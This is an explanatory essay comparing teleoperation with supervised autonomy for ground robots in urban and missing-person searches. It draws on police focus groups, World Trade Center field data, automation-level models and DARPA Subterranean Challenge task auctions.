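# Human authority over ground-robot teams in urban search: supervision compared with teleoperation

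## Urban search and the proposal to supervise robots rather than drive them

Urban search is the work of finding people who are trapped or lost in a built-up area. Rescuers have used ground robots for some of this work since the collapse of the World Trade Center in 2001, usually with a person watching the robot's video and steering it by remote control. Some researchers now propose that one person assign tasks to several robots and oversee them while they drive themselves. Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, at George Mason University and Virginia Tech, recently proposed a version of this for police forces in *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (February 2026). They argue that supervised robots would let a short-staffed force search more ground and would leave people in charge. Both claims need checking, and the second is harder to assess.

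### Two operations with one name

"Urban search" refers to two different jobs. One follows an earthquake, a landslide or an explosion. The International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG, 2021), a network with its secretariat inside the United Nations, defines this job as locating, extricating and first stabilising people trapped in a confined space or under debris after a sudden large-scale collapse. Passers-by start digging at once. Local emergency services arrive within minutes and regional or national teams within hours, while foreign teams take days and come only if the government asks for them. The affected country's emergency management authority keeps overall command, even after foreign teams arrive.

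In the United States, 28 federal task forces do much of the specialist work. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's funding notice *Fiscal Year 2026 National Urban Search and Rescue Response System* (2026), each must keep at least 140 trained, deployable members and eight search-dog teams. Michigan Public (2025) reported that most members come from firefighting, and that others include paramedics, doctors and engineers. In 2025 the system sent 43 of its resources to seven major disasters, where they searched or assessed 5,075 structures and rescued, saved or assisted 208 people. That is about 24 structures for every person helped, so much of the work is confirming that nobody is there. INSARAG's *Foz do Iguaçu Declaration 2026* (2026) describes "unprecedented resource constraints" across the humanitarian field and encourages teams to use artificial intelligence and other digital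 tools "where appropriate".

The other job is a police search for a missing person in a town with intact buildings. Searchers don't know whether the person is hiding, walking or already on a bus. In Virginia, where Zhou and colleagues did their research, patrol officers take the initial report, and detectives then have up to two hours to learn more about the person. Meanwhile, an incident commander tries to gather enough people and sends out patrol officers, detectives and, if available, search-and-rescue teams. British forces train specialist advisers to plan and manage police searches, including those for missing people, according to the College of Policing's *Police search advisor* course page.

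Missing-person searches are also urgent. The College of Policing's *Missing person investigations* (2016), the official guidance for British police, grades every report by risk and calls for immediate, intensive action on those at the highest level. The volume of reports makes that hard to sustain. Police in England and Wales spend more than three million hours a year on missing-person reports, the equivalent of 1,562 full-time officers, according to a 2022 review of policing cited by the charity Missing People.

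People with dementia make up a large share of the urgent cases. Japan's National Police Agency counted 17,345 missing-person reports in 2025 for people with known or suspected dementia, and 573 of those people were found dead, according to Jiji Press' *17,345 Dementia Sufferers Reported Missing in Japan in 2025* (2026). The agency also analyzed for the first time what led to each discovery, and found that reports from the public accounted for about 47% and police work such as patrols and questioning for about 17%. A commander in this kind of search should therefore expect the most useful information to come from outside the search team, at an unpredictable time, and to require changes to the current plan.

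Collapsed-building and police searches differ in staffing and terrain, which affects what robots could do in each. A task force with 140 members can probably spare a specialist to drive one robot into a collapsed building, but a small police department at night may not have that person. A robot that can drive on sidewalks may also be useless on rubble. As Zhou and colleagues point out, most earlier research on search robots dealt with disasters. Much of the evidence about controlling them therefore comes from collapsed buildings and should be applied to police searches with some care.

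### Driving and supervising

Suppose a man in his eighties with dementia walks out of his suburban house at nine in the evening, and his wife calls the police half an hour later. The search commander has five officers and three small ground robots with cameras. Two robots go along the sidewalks, one in each direction from the house, and the third follows a creek.

These are sensible places to look. One police lieutenant told Zhou and colleagues that roughly half of missing older adults are found on or beside sidewalks. The creek is on the list because it is dangerous. In Japan in 2024, 491 people with dementia died after going missing, and The Japan Times (2025) reported that 115 of the bodies were in or near a river and another 79 in irrigation channels or gutters, together about two in five. About half of the 491 were within a kilometre of where the person had disappeared. Japanese towns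 have more irrigation channels than Virginian suburbs do, so these figures don't give the odds for the man in the example, but they explain why a commander would want the water checked early.

Under **teleoperation**, a person continuously steers a robot from a distance, usually by watching its video. Three robots need either three drivers or one driver who moves a robot, parks it and switches to the next. If three officers drive, two are left to interview the wife, knock on doors and walk through back gardens.

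Under **supervised autonomy**, the robot carries out assigned tasks by itself while a person sets goals, watches and can take over. An officer marks three routes on a map, and the robots follow them, steering around parked cars and pedestrians. That officer is a supervisor, a role the commander can fill or give to someone else. ("Operator" means anyone at the robot controls, whether driving or supervising.) If each robot needs attention only occasionally, this is lightweight supervision, and in the example it would free two officers.

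**Situation awareness** is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. When the creek robot stops, the supervisor needs to know that it has stopped, but it is more useful to know that it stopped at a locked gate and so has not searched the bank beyond, and that the man, if he is still walking, could reach the main road in ten minutes. **Cognitive load** is the mental effort a task demands. In the example, it includes keeping track of three positions while listening to a radio and being questioned by a relative. Researchers often measure cognitive load with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was.

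Letting the robots steer themselves changes what an officer knows about the search and how much thought the work takes, not always for the better. An officer who drives the creek robot knows the next few metres of bank well but may know nothing about the sidewalks. A supervisor can have a wider view, but only if the robots send the right information, and three robots that keep sending trivial messages could take as much thought as driving one.

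Much of the equipment that responders now use is driven remotely rather than supervised. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security brought first responders to El Paso to assess a four-legged robot built on Boston Dynamics' Spot, which responders move remotely into a hazardous area to look around from a safe distance (Newsroom America, *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach*, 2026). *Lessons from the Field* (2026), a case study of robots at an industrial emergency, reports that research robots have functions that lighten the operator's work, such as supervised exploration, but finds a "significant gap" between them and commercial robots. *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (2025), a survey of emergency workers, starts from a similar premise, that technical advances have not fully become effective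 tools in the field.

Price is a separate obstacle. Seattle's police bomb squad used a federal grant to buy a single Spot for $360,000, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). Zhou and colleagues envision a much cheaper fleet that a small or mid-sized department could buy and run without technical experts, though they name no price.

### The Virginia focus groups

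Robot fleets are not yet widely used in missing-person searches, so Zhou and colleagues held focus groups with eight police officers from five Virginia agencies instead of observing fleets in use. The officers ranged from detectives to a major, and all had worked on searches for lost people. Three came from Fairfax City, the smallest of the five departments, which has 69 sworn officers for about 26,000 residents, while neighbouring Fairfax County has around 1,500 for more than a million. The researchers recruited whomever they could reach, which is common in studies of police because heavy workloads and confidentiality rules make officers hard to recruit. The eight may therefore not be typical even of Virginia officers.

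Each session lasted about 90 minutes and opened with a few slides showing cheap ground robots on campus patrol. The researchers kept the slides modest to avoid overselling the technology. The officers then talked about their work, their difficulties and what robots might do for them. In one prompt, very close to the example above, the researchers asked them to imagine having three ground robots for a search in a residential area, and to say how they would deploy them and what they would need to know to decide the routes.

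The researchers did not record the sessions, to respect confidentiality. One led the discussion while two others took notes independently, and the three reconciled their notes straight afterwards. The leader also summarised key points back to the officers during the session so they could correct mistakes. These are good precautions against mishearing, but they cannot replace a transcript. The published results include very few direct quotations from the officers, so readers mostly have to trust the paraphrase.

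The officers said they did not have enough people. Commanders often could not cover several likely places at once, especially when the search area grew quickly, and they could draw on extra resources from other units or agencies only after an official "critical missing" designation. Teams kept reporting clues, sightings and places where they had found nothing, and after each round the commander had to revise the plan and keep scattered units informed. These revisions drew on the person's habits, the map and published guidance on how lost people behave. Searchers grew tired and sometimes had to go back over ground they had already covered because the missing person might still be moving. The results include little about robots beyond the comments of one lieutenant, who said that "even small reductions in workload matter" and was open to help from robots or AI if it made up for missing staff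 or reduced the work of coordination.

Because of these complaints, Zhou and colleagues recommend supervising robots rather than driving them. Much of a search is repetitive, such as sweeping a set route, rescanning a likely area, or following a sidewalk or the edge of a creek. Robots could do this work and free officers for tasks that need judgment, such as interviewing the family. But a robot that demands constant attention only replaces one chore with another, so the robots should run their assigned routes under lightweight supervision rather than be "teleoperated devices". They should also continuously report their status in a form that suits the commander's repeated replanning. A status report here is a message about a robot's task, position, findings, coverage or faults. Zhou and colleagues conclude that if the robots are also cheap and easy to maintain, they can extend a search "while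 preserving human authority and reducing cognitive load".

That conclusion is the authors' own. In the results section, no officer compares driving a robot with supervising one. A summary table lists the need for "low-burden operation" among the empirical findings, but the closest support for it is the lieutenant's remark, which was about workload in general. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that the findings "show" ground robots could ease mental and physical strain. Eight officers' descriptions of their strain cannot show this, because the researchers tested no robots and did not measure anyone's workload with or without them.

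The recommendation may still be right. It follows from the complaints, and a department with five people on shift plainly cannot spare three of them to drive. Its weak point is the assumption that supervising takes little effort. Zhou and colleagues themselves note, in reviewing earlier research, that the mental demands of monitoring several robots often cancel out the efficiency gained by using them. They propose better interfaces as a remedy, but the focus groups could not show whether such interfaces work. That would require experiments with robots, or at least with simulators.

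### What human authority consists of

Zhou and colleagues do not define the "human authority" they want to preserve. In the search for the man with dementia, it consists of four separate powers, and a robot system can protect some of them while weakening the others.

One is the power to set goals. The commander decides that the creek matters more tonight than the shopping street, and that finding the man quickly matters more than searching every yard. The design by Zhou and colleagues largely provides for this power. A commander assigns robots by selecting areas or paths on a map, or by giving short plain-language instructions, and the software drives the robots.

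Zhou and colleagues also want commanders to be able to accept, edit or reject changes that the software proposes. At ten o'clock, for example, a neighbour reports an old man near the bus stop, and the software proposes moving a robot off the southern sidewalk to look. The value of this power depends on whether the commander has enough time and information to edit or reject the proposal.

Stopping a robot differs from refusing a plan because the robot must halt immediately and nobody has to propose an alternative. The creek robot may be rolling towards the water, or it may have found the man and be frightening him into the road. Somebody has to be able to stop it, and the command has to reach it even where the radio link is poor. Zhou and colleagues describe controls for assigning tasks, changing priorities and ordering a second scan, but no stop control, which is a surprising gap in a design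 for robots that would share a sidewalk with the public.

The last power, answering for decisions, is also a burden. If the man dies, his family and perhaps a court will ask why nobody reached the creek before midnight, and a person will have to explain. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask for a record of each change to the plan and who approved it.

One person does not have to hold all four powers. A supervisor might have the stop button while the commander approves changes and a police chief answers to the family. Zhou and colleagues also cite research suggesting that search teams already tend to make decisions together rather than leave them to a single commander, so the powers may already be divided before any robot arrives. Sharing them can work well, but it becomes a problem when the person who must answer for a decision had no real chance to refuse it. If the creek robot left the bank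 at five past ten because the commander, between two radio calls, tapped "accept" without reading the proposal, the record would show that a human approved the move, although the software had in practice made the choice.

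## How teleoperation works and where it fails

In teleoperation, an officer steers the creek robot by hand and decides every movement it makes. That may not leave the officer fully in charge, because the officer sees only a narrow and slightly old picture of the creek and may have very little idea of what is there. Researchers have studied this problem in real and simulated rescues since 2001.

### The control loop

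Teleoperation works as a loop, and each step loses some information. The robot's camera films the ground ahead, and a radio link carries the video to the officer's screen. The officer decides what to do and moves a joystick or presses a key. The radio carries that command back, the robot moves, and the camera films the result.

A small robot's camera sits close to the ground and covers a narrow angle in front. The officer can scrape the robot against a fence post without seeing it, or drive past a man sitting against the bank two metres to the left. The radio link has limited capacity (bandwidth), so the robot compresses the video, which loses detail. Compressing, sending and unpacking each frame also delays the picture, which may coarsen, freeze or vanish when the signal weakens.

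The operator's screen is flat, which makes distance and size hard to judge. A stone near the lens can look like a boulder farther away. A camera bolted to the robot also tilts with it, so a bank that falls away to one side can look almost level.

The officer then has to fill in what is missing. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how remotely driven robots and their operators judge terrain. It reports that operators concentrate on a few conspicuous spots rather than the whole scene, and that their judgement becomes less consistent as their workload rises. Operators can also look straight at a hazard and fail to recognise it.

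Even a good decision may not produce the intended movement. Wheels slip on wet leaves, and the officer can't feel it as a driver in a car would. Feng and colleagues point out that the robot's sensors may detect the first vibrations of a slip that the operator misses. This helps the officer only if the display shows it.

### What half a second costs

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the creek robot moves at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace. The video and the returning command together take 0.5 seconds, and the officer needs 0.7 seconds to notice a hole in the bank and react. Before the correction takes effect, the robot travels

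1 m/s × (0.5 s + 0.7 s) = 1.2 m

and it then needs some further distance to brake. If the hole was a metre away when the camera filmed it, the robot is already in it.

More than half of the 1.2 metres the robot travels before a correction comes from the officer's reaction time, so even an instant radio link would leave 0.7 metres. Driving at 0.25 metres per second would cut the distance to 0.3 metres, but covering 200 metres of bank would then take over 13 minutes instead of a little over three, and the missing man may still be walking. Varying delays are harder to handle because a driver can learn to steer early for a constant half-second delay but not for one that keeps changing.

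Another remedy is what Feng and colleagues call safeguarded teleoperation. A person still steers, but the robot checks each command against its own sensor data and blocks those that would cause a collision or a fall. It can do this without waiting for the radio or for a person to react. The driver gives up some control, and only some systems let the driver override a blocked command.

### The World Trade Center, 2001

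Researchers were first able to study people working with robots in a real rescue after the attack on the World Trade Center. Casper and Murphy (2003) analysed the data in *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* and reported 17 findings and 11 recommendations. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) gives detailed figures on how the robots performed, many of them from analysis of the robots' video.

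Between 11 and 21 September, rescuers called the robots out eight times but used them only four times, to search eight voids, or gaps in the rubble. A robot spent an average of 6 minutes 44 seconds in a void. Rescuers most often used a tracked vehicle the size of a shoebox, which received power and commands through a cable. Robots like it could go 5 to 20 metres into the pile, while a camera on a pole could see about 2 metres in. Operators steered all the robots by hand, and none of the models used on the rubble had an interface that would have let a computer drive it.

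Seeing was a much bigger problem for operators than delay can have been. The shoebox-sized robots had a top speed of under 8 centimetres per second, so they would travel only about 9 centimetres during the 1.2-second delay in the illustration. But loose paper filled most of the voids, the robots often sank into it, and something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run. Operators had no sense of depth and no side vision, so robots rolled over things or caught on obstacles just out of view. For an average of 8.9% of a run, the robot was either perched on rubble or in the wrong configuration for the terrain.

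Keith Jones, a Texas Tech University researcher who later studied the teleoperation of search robots, told Vision Systems Design (2011) that the robots performed well overall but "got stuck, a lot". A stuck robot wastes time and can destabilise the area rescuers are trying to search.

The operators spent about a tenth of the shoebox-sized robots' running time adjusting the headlights, although they knew that the camera's automatic brightness correction largely cancelled the effect. They told the researchers they were trying anything to get a better view of surroundings they did not recognise.

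These figures come from eight voids and a few operators. The team accidentally recorded over the tapes of two runs, and the police did not allow filming outside the voids, so the researchers usually could not compare the robot's footage with its surroundings. Murphy also led one of the four robot teams, and her judgement that the robots performed well rests mainly on their acceptance by rescue workers. Her reports of problems are more convincing because, as a team leader, she had little incentive to exaggerate them.

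### The Miami exercise

In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke, Murphy and colleagues (2004) studied five people teleoperating robots during a realistic 16-hour disaster drill. Field operations began at 10:30 p.m., and teams could request a robot by radio. The researchers filmed the robot's view and the operator, then classified what the operators said.

The robots stood still 49% of the time. About half of the operators' statements were about noticing or understanding what was in front of them, including what the robot was doing. Only 16% described the state of the environment or connected what the operator saw with something already known, although a searcher needs to make that connection. Operators seem to have spent a lot of effort working out the robot's situation before they could use it to search.

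Stopping may be useful, since a person searching on foot also stops to look. The study did not establish that the operators stopped because they were confused. Operators with better situation awareness talked more with their teammates about search strategy, but five operators are too few to show whether talking improved their awareness or whether understanding the scene gave them more to say.

Fatigue probably made things worse. More than two decades later, Murphy told the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems Technology that travel, long days, little sleep and pressure to make the robot work leave operators at disasters with high levels of cognitive fatigue. A police officer driving a robot at midnight, near the end of a shift, may be similarly tired, even if a sidewalk is easier to understand than rubble.

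### Two people for one robot

At the World Trade Center, one person usually drove the robot while another handled its cable or safety rope. The cable handler pulled an average of 7.75 times per run to prevent tangles and 9.25 times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the rubble, or more than twice a minute in total.

Operators in the Miami drill turned to teammates when they could not make sense of the video, which is a reason to have a second person even when the robot has no cable to handle. In the master's thesis behind the study, also titled *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke (2004) concludes that searching with a robot is a task for a team rather than an individual.

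In *The Impact of Single-Operator Versus Team Tele-Operation of a Search Vehicle* (2013), Matheson, Donmez and colleagues tested this in a simulator at the University of Toronto with 24 students who had no experience with the system. Eight worked alone, driving a vehicle and operating its hazard sensors. The other 16 worked in pairs, with one person driving while the other ran the sensors and gave directions. After 15 minutes of training and a practice mission, they searched a tunnel network for a source of noxious gas and a school for three sources of radiation.

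The pairs finished faster in both places and rated the system as more usable. In the school, which had more obstacles, people working alone switched their gaze between the two screens about twice as often as both members of a pair combined. The researchers found no significant difference in collisions, mistakes or any of the NASA-TLX workload ratings they collected, so there is no sign that sharing the work made it feel easier for either person.

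With only eight pairs and eight individuals, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in collisions or workload. Each pair and each individual operated one vehicle, so the experiment did not test whether two officers sharing a robot achieve more than two officers with a robot each, or than one with a robot and one on foot. A police commander would need to know this when assigning officers. In the search for the man with dementia, the commander has five officers, too few for two-person crews on all three robots.

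### Where a driver is still better

Teleoperation is still useful because a person can often recognise terrain that software misjudges. Feng and colleagues note that software that judges ground by its shape may classify a bush as an obstacle because it sticks up, while a person can see that the robot could push through. They conclude that remote operation remains critical in hazardous or unstructured places where full autonomy is unreliable. Their survey of existing research explains why drivers and software would disagree, but it does not measure how often drivers outperform software.

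Teleoperation also suits short, delicate jobs that are unlikely to recur. If the creek robot reaches a gate with an awkward latch, a person working its arm may open it sooner than anyone could program the movement. A robot wedged between two roots needs someone to back it up slightly, look at the result and try something else. At the World Trade Center, a crew righted an overturned robot with a few careful pulls on its safety rope. A supervisor might take over an otherwise autonomous robot for a minute to do such a job, rather than drive it all night.

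The robot in the Department of Homeland Security's El Paso trial is equipped for this kind of work. According to Newsroom America, it has a manipulation arm and can carry environmental sensors, and the department names bomb technicians among its likely users. Responders also assessed mobile ad hoc networks, in which radios pass signals to one another without fixed infrastructure, for use deep inside buildings where coverage is unreliable. The account includes no performance results, but it is evidence that the department still considers remotely moved robots worth testing and still has to work on the radio link.

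The case for teleoperation is weaker in a police search. When Murphy called autonomous control "unrealistic at this time" in 2004, she was writing about rubble, which she contrasted with a smooth hallway, a sidewalk or a park. Two of the three robots in the dementia search are on sidewalks. Murphy also thought autonomy undesirable in the near term because rescue workers did not trust it, and police officers may distrust it as much.

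Murphy's other work suggests dividing the job between people and software. Murphy and Casper (2002), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Robot-Assisted Urban Search and Rescue*, found that people made more errors in controlling robots than in deciding where to use them, and suggested that software could take over many routine activities. If that pattern holds generally, it makes sense to automate steering first. Murphy later told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) that her team had originally assumed all its robots would be autonomous, but had learned that people and robots must cooperate. She wanted a robot clever enough to spare its operator "the minutiae of teleoperation".

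### In control but poorly informed

Teleoperation is designed to give the driver complete control of a robot, including the power to stop it, but that control lasts only while the link works. At the World Trade Center, a crane operator uncovered a set of tunnels, and searchers had 20 minutes to look inside before the cranes started again. They sent in the Solem, a larger, faster robot controlled by radio. During a seven-minute run, the signal cut in and out for 1 minute 40 seconds, and the link failed as the robot was returning, about 10 metres from the entrance. The Solem had no onboard computer that could have driven it back into range. When the crew pulled on its safety rope, the rope broke, and they never recovered the robot.

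Teams can also make poor decisions when the link works, because they can miss what the video shows. In the wreckage of one tower, a robot's camera showed three sets of human remains. Numerous members of the task force watched the video several times and identified only one. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they later reviewed the tape. The people at the site had full authority to investigate further, but they didn't know the other remains were there. If those had been survivors lying still under grey dust, the team might have moved on without them.

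In a police search, the driver watches the video, but the commander usually hears a summary. Suppose the officer driving the creek robot keeps the camera on the water's edge, where the robot might fall in, and never looks properly at the bushes on the left. The officer reports that the creek is clear, so the commander crosses it off the map and sends the robot elsewhere. People made every choice, but the commander didn't know that only half the creek had been searched.

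Casper and Murphy called for more research on topics including formal models of the robot's state, the state of the world and what has been observed. In the creek search, even a simple record of where the camera had pointed would show that the left bank had not been searched, so the commander could decide whether to send someone back.

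## How supervised autonomy divides the work

In supervised autonomy, software makes some of a driver's decisions, and designs differ in which ones. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot team whose operator had four options, which cover most of the range of designs.

### From steering to full autonomy

Human control ranges from teleoperation to full autonomy. With waypoints, a person marks points on a map and the robot drives between them, finding its own way around obstacles. In directed autonomy, robots choose their own actions, but a person assigns tasks or marks priority areas. Under full autonomy, a person sets the purpose of the search and then leaves the robots alone.

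| Mode | Who chooses the goal | Who chooses the route | Who controls the motion | Who notices failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Person | Person | Person | The driver, if the video shows it |
| Waypoints | Person | Person picks the points, robot the path between them | Robot | Robot, if it cannot reach a point; person, if the point was a bad choice |
| Directed autonomy | Person sets tasks and priorities, software picks the rest | Robot | Robot | Robot, for physical faults; supervisor, for gaps in the search |
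| Full autonomy | Person beforehand, software afterwards | Robot | Robot | Robot, or nobody until it returns |

The last column matters most for finding a missing person. A robot can often detect that it is tipping over or stuck, but its software may register no fault if its camera misses one side of the creek. Someone who knows what the search is for has to notice the missed area, and in directed autonomy that person may look at this robot only once every ten minutes.

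### Levels and functions

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then a shorter list, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

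Levels 5 and 6 can produce different searches, although their definitions look similar. Suppose the software proposes sending a robot to the bus stop while the commander is on the radio for 40 seconds. At level 5 the robot waits for approval, but at level 6, with a 30-second limit, it leaves when the limit expires, even though the commander hasn't read the proposal.

A single number can't describe how automated a whole robot is, however. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. If an officer draws a route along the creek and the robot follows it without help, avoiding roots and holes, its movement is highly automated. But its decisions are barely automated, because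 the officer chose where to search and the robot may not be able to tell a man from a tree stump.

A police department can therefore learn very little about who will run the search from the word "autonomous" on a robot's specification sheet. A robot that drives itself very well may still need an officer to make every search decision, and one that an officer has to drive may assess on its own whether a person it has found is badly hurt.

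### A competition with one supervisor per team

Much of the practical evidence on directed autonomy comes from the Subterranean Challenge, a competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2018 to 2021. Teams sent robots into underground courses they had never seen to find objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins representing survivors. In the two main qualifying events, held in a mine in 2019 and a never-commissioned nuclear facility in 2020, each course contained 20 objects. Teams knew in advance what kinds of object to look for and scored a point for each one they located to within 5 metres (Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues, 2022, *CERBERUS*).

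Only one team member, the Human Supervisor, could manage the robots during the 60-minute run, so a team that needed a driver for each robot could not use several at once. Communications in the final were also severely limited (*ArtPlanner*, 2023), so a robot that needed constant instructions would often have stood still.

DARPA capped the number of reports, so each wrong guess left fewer for the remaining objects. Robinson and colleagues give the limits as 40 reports for 20 objects in the qualifying events and 45 reports for 40 objects in the final. A supervisor in the final could waste only five reports and still have a chance of a perfect score.

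The competition was a fair test of whether one person could run a robot search of unknown ground, but it was easier to command than a police search would be. The objects did not move, and no relative or patrol officer called with new information. A crew of up to nine, more people than the commander in the dementia search has in total, also had half an hour to set up the robots and base station.

### How CSIRO's robots share out a search

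The team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, began with manual waypoints and moved to directed autonomy later. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), which describes the team's system, reports that the robots could only follow waypoints at a trial event in April 2019. By the mine event that August, they could do some exploring by themselves, but the operators had had little time to train with this function and tended to prefer manual waypoints. This preference was a disadvantage because placing waypoints depended on good communications and the radio network was unreliable.

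At the nuclear facility, the robots explored for long periods without help, but they clumped together. The team therefore added a way for the robots to divide the work, and tested it in a Queensland cave after the official cave event was cancelled because of the pandemic.

Each robot first scans its surroundings with a laser and shares the results, so every robot can build a map that includes what the others have seen. The software creates an exploration task wherever mapped space borders unmapped space. It can also create a task for a robot to drive back towards the base and exchange data.

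The robots then hold an auction. Each robot calculates its bid for a task from the task's reward and the time it would need to complete it, then broadcasts the bid to the others. The highest bid wins. Every robot applies the same rules to the bids it receives, so the auction needs no central auctioneer, and robots within radio range of one another can keep dividing up the work after losing contact with the supervisor.

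The robot that wins a task plans a path and drives itself. If it leaves a tunnel branch unexplored, any other robot that has received the map can explore it. When the operator calls a robot home, another can immediately take over the tasks it gives up.

Poor radio links complicate this division of work. At the nuclear facility, single robots and small groups were out of contact with the operator for up to ten minutes. During such gaps, the supervisor's map is out of date, and two robots may carry out the same task, or one may finish a task without the others receiving the update. The robots save important messages and exchange them when they meet, and a set of rules reconciles their task lists.

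The supervisor can add a task without choosing a robot for it, and the robots bid for it as they would for any other. The supervisor can also draw a priority region, which raises or lowers the importance of the tasks inside it or effectively closes the area off. A region can apply to just one robot or one type of task. The developers describe priority regions as powerful but hard to use, and they were working on simpler ways to do common things, such as assigning a job to a specific robot.

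The robots' detectors raised many false alarms, so the operator reviewed the picture and location of each possible find before submitting a report. In terms of the four functions, the team had heavily automated movement and largely automated the choice of where to explore, but left the final judgement about each object to the operator.

Robinson and colleagues, several of whom work at CSIRO, report that directed autonomy was the CSIRO team's most effective mode in the competition. The team tied for the top score in the final and came second because its last find was later than the winner's. The result shows that the arrangement can work very well with an expert operator, but not how much of the success came from the operator's guidance. The same researchers later examined that question in a 16-mission field study.

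Other teams gave their supervisors a similar role. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a fleet in which each robot could operate without human intervention. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes a software assistant that turned the supervisor's chores into task cards. The supervisor did not have to focus on a particular robot unless a critical task appeared. This helps the supervisor notice a failure, provided the software detects it and creates a card for it.

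### A small auction

This example uses invented numbers and a simpler formula than CSIRO's. A neighbour has reported an old man near the bus shelter, so the supervisor adds a 100-point task to go and look. Two robots have finished their sidewalks, and the third is halfway along the creek. Each robot subtracts 10 points per minute of travel, plus a further amount that is larger when its battery is low.

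| Robot | Travel time | Travel cost | Battery cost | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North sidewalk | 3 minutes | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| South sidewalk | 5 minutes | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Creek | 4 minutes | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The creek robot wins with 50 because the nearest robot's battery is low. That would be a poor choice if searching the rest of the creek is urgent, since the trip to the shelter and back takes eight minutes.

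CSIRO's robots deal with this by basing each bid on their whole task list. A robot works out the total reward for its list with and without the new task, then bids the difference. Suppose each minute of delay at the creek reduces the reward by 5 points. The detour's 8-minute delay then reduces it by 40 points, so the creek robot's bid falls to 10 and the south robot wins with 45.

Suppose the engineer who set up the software had set the penalty for delay at the creek at half a point per minute. The penalty for the detour would be only 4 points, so the creek robot would win again, 46 to 45, and leave the bank. The engineer, rather than anyone on duty, would have made that decision months earlier by choosing a number, probably without thinking of this creek.

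The CSIRO team found auction rewards hard to tune, and *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024), a review of lessons from the competition, adds that they needed tuning for different environments. For the cave test, the team gave every exploration task the same reward and set its priority by the size of the opening, so the robots followed the main passage first and filled in the details later. This works for mapping a cave, but in a suburb it could send robots down the widest streets first and delay finding a confused man sitting in a gap between two hedges.

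Priority settings return some of this power to the supervisor. In CSIRO's system, a higher-priority task always comes before a lower-priority one, whatever their rewards. If the supervisor marks the creek as a priority, the robot finishes the bank before it moves on to the shelter. The commander's power to set goals therefore depends on how quickly the supervisor can mark that region, using a tool that its developers found awkward.

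### Changing a mission that is already running

An operator may still find it hard to redirect a robot that drives itself. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes an interface from the Technical University of Darmstadt with three control levels. In direct control, the operator drives with a gamepad. In high-level control, the operator orders basic actions, such as driving to a waypoint or pointing the camera at something, and the robot carries them out. In supervisory control, the robot works through a whole mission while the operator watches the task list and planned path.

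The supervising operator can pause the mission, skip a task, go back to the previous one or stop altogether. The software may prompt the operator for help, for instance to confirm that it has found a victim. But to change the mission itself, or to make the robot do something its current program doesn't support, the operator has to halt it.

In the dementia search, a supervisor using a CSIRO-style system could add the bus shelter to the task list while all three robots kept moving. With a Hector-style interface, the supervisor would have to stop one robot, give it new orders and later send it back to the creek. The stop command also resets the mission, so someone would need to remember how far along the bank the robot had got.

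Halting has the advantage that the robot can't carry out half of the old plan and half of the new one, and the supervisor knows exactly when the change took effect. The delay hardly matters with one robot on a sidewalk, but it would matter more to a commander who revises the plan every few minutes. The two designs were also used for different jobs. At one competition where the Darmstadt team used two robots, each had its own operator and interface, whereas CSIRO's supervisor supervised a fleet.

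*Deployment of an Aerial Multi-agent System for Automated Task Execution* (2025) describes a drone system in underground mines that combines the two approaches. The software divides tasks among the drones, but an operator on the surface can add new tasks during a mission or command a particular drone directly. CSIRO's developers wanted to make direct commands easier.

When a robot has several control modes, operators can mistake one for another. At competitions, Darmstadt's operators sometimes thought the gamepad was controlling the robot's arm when it was set to drive, which led to minor collisions even though they had full authority over the robot. The team then gave arm control its own colour scheme.

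### Giving orders by map and in words

A supervisor can tell the robots what to do by tapping a point, drawing a path or outlining an area on a map. These orders can be exact or loose. An operator of CSIRO's drones could specify a precise position, to get a drone through a narrow opening, or only a surface it had to reach, which was roughly equivalent to "go 100 metres down the tunnel".

A map is useful for showing robots where to go, but much less useful for explaining how or why. Entering "Search the creek up to the footbridge, stay on the path, and if you find him keep your distance and call me" on a map would take a lot of tapping. A supervisor could also call up a preset play, a stored routine for several robots, but only if someone had prepared a suitable one. These limits make plain language attractive, and Zhou and colleagues want to offer it to police alongside a map.

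In a typical design, a large language model receives the order together with a description of the map, the robots and the actions they can perform. It turns the order into a structured plan that specifies which robot does what, in what sequence and under what conditions. Ordinary navigation software then drives the robots.

The model can make mistakes even when every step of its plan is valid. If the creek has two footbridges, it may pick the wrong one. The order doesn't specify which bank to search, so the model may choose one without telling anyone. It may also include the route in its plan but omit the condition about keeping a distance. Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, but a human deputy would also find an order that fits two bridges ambiguous.

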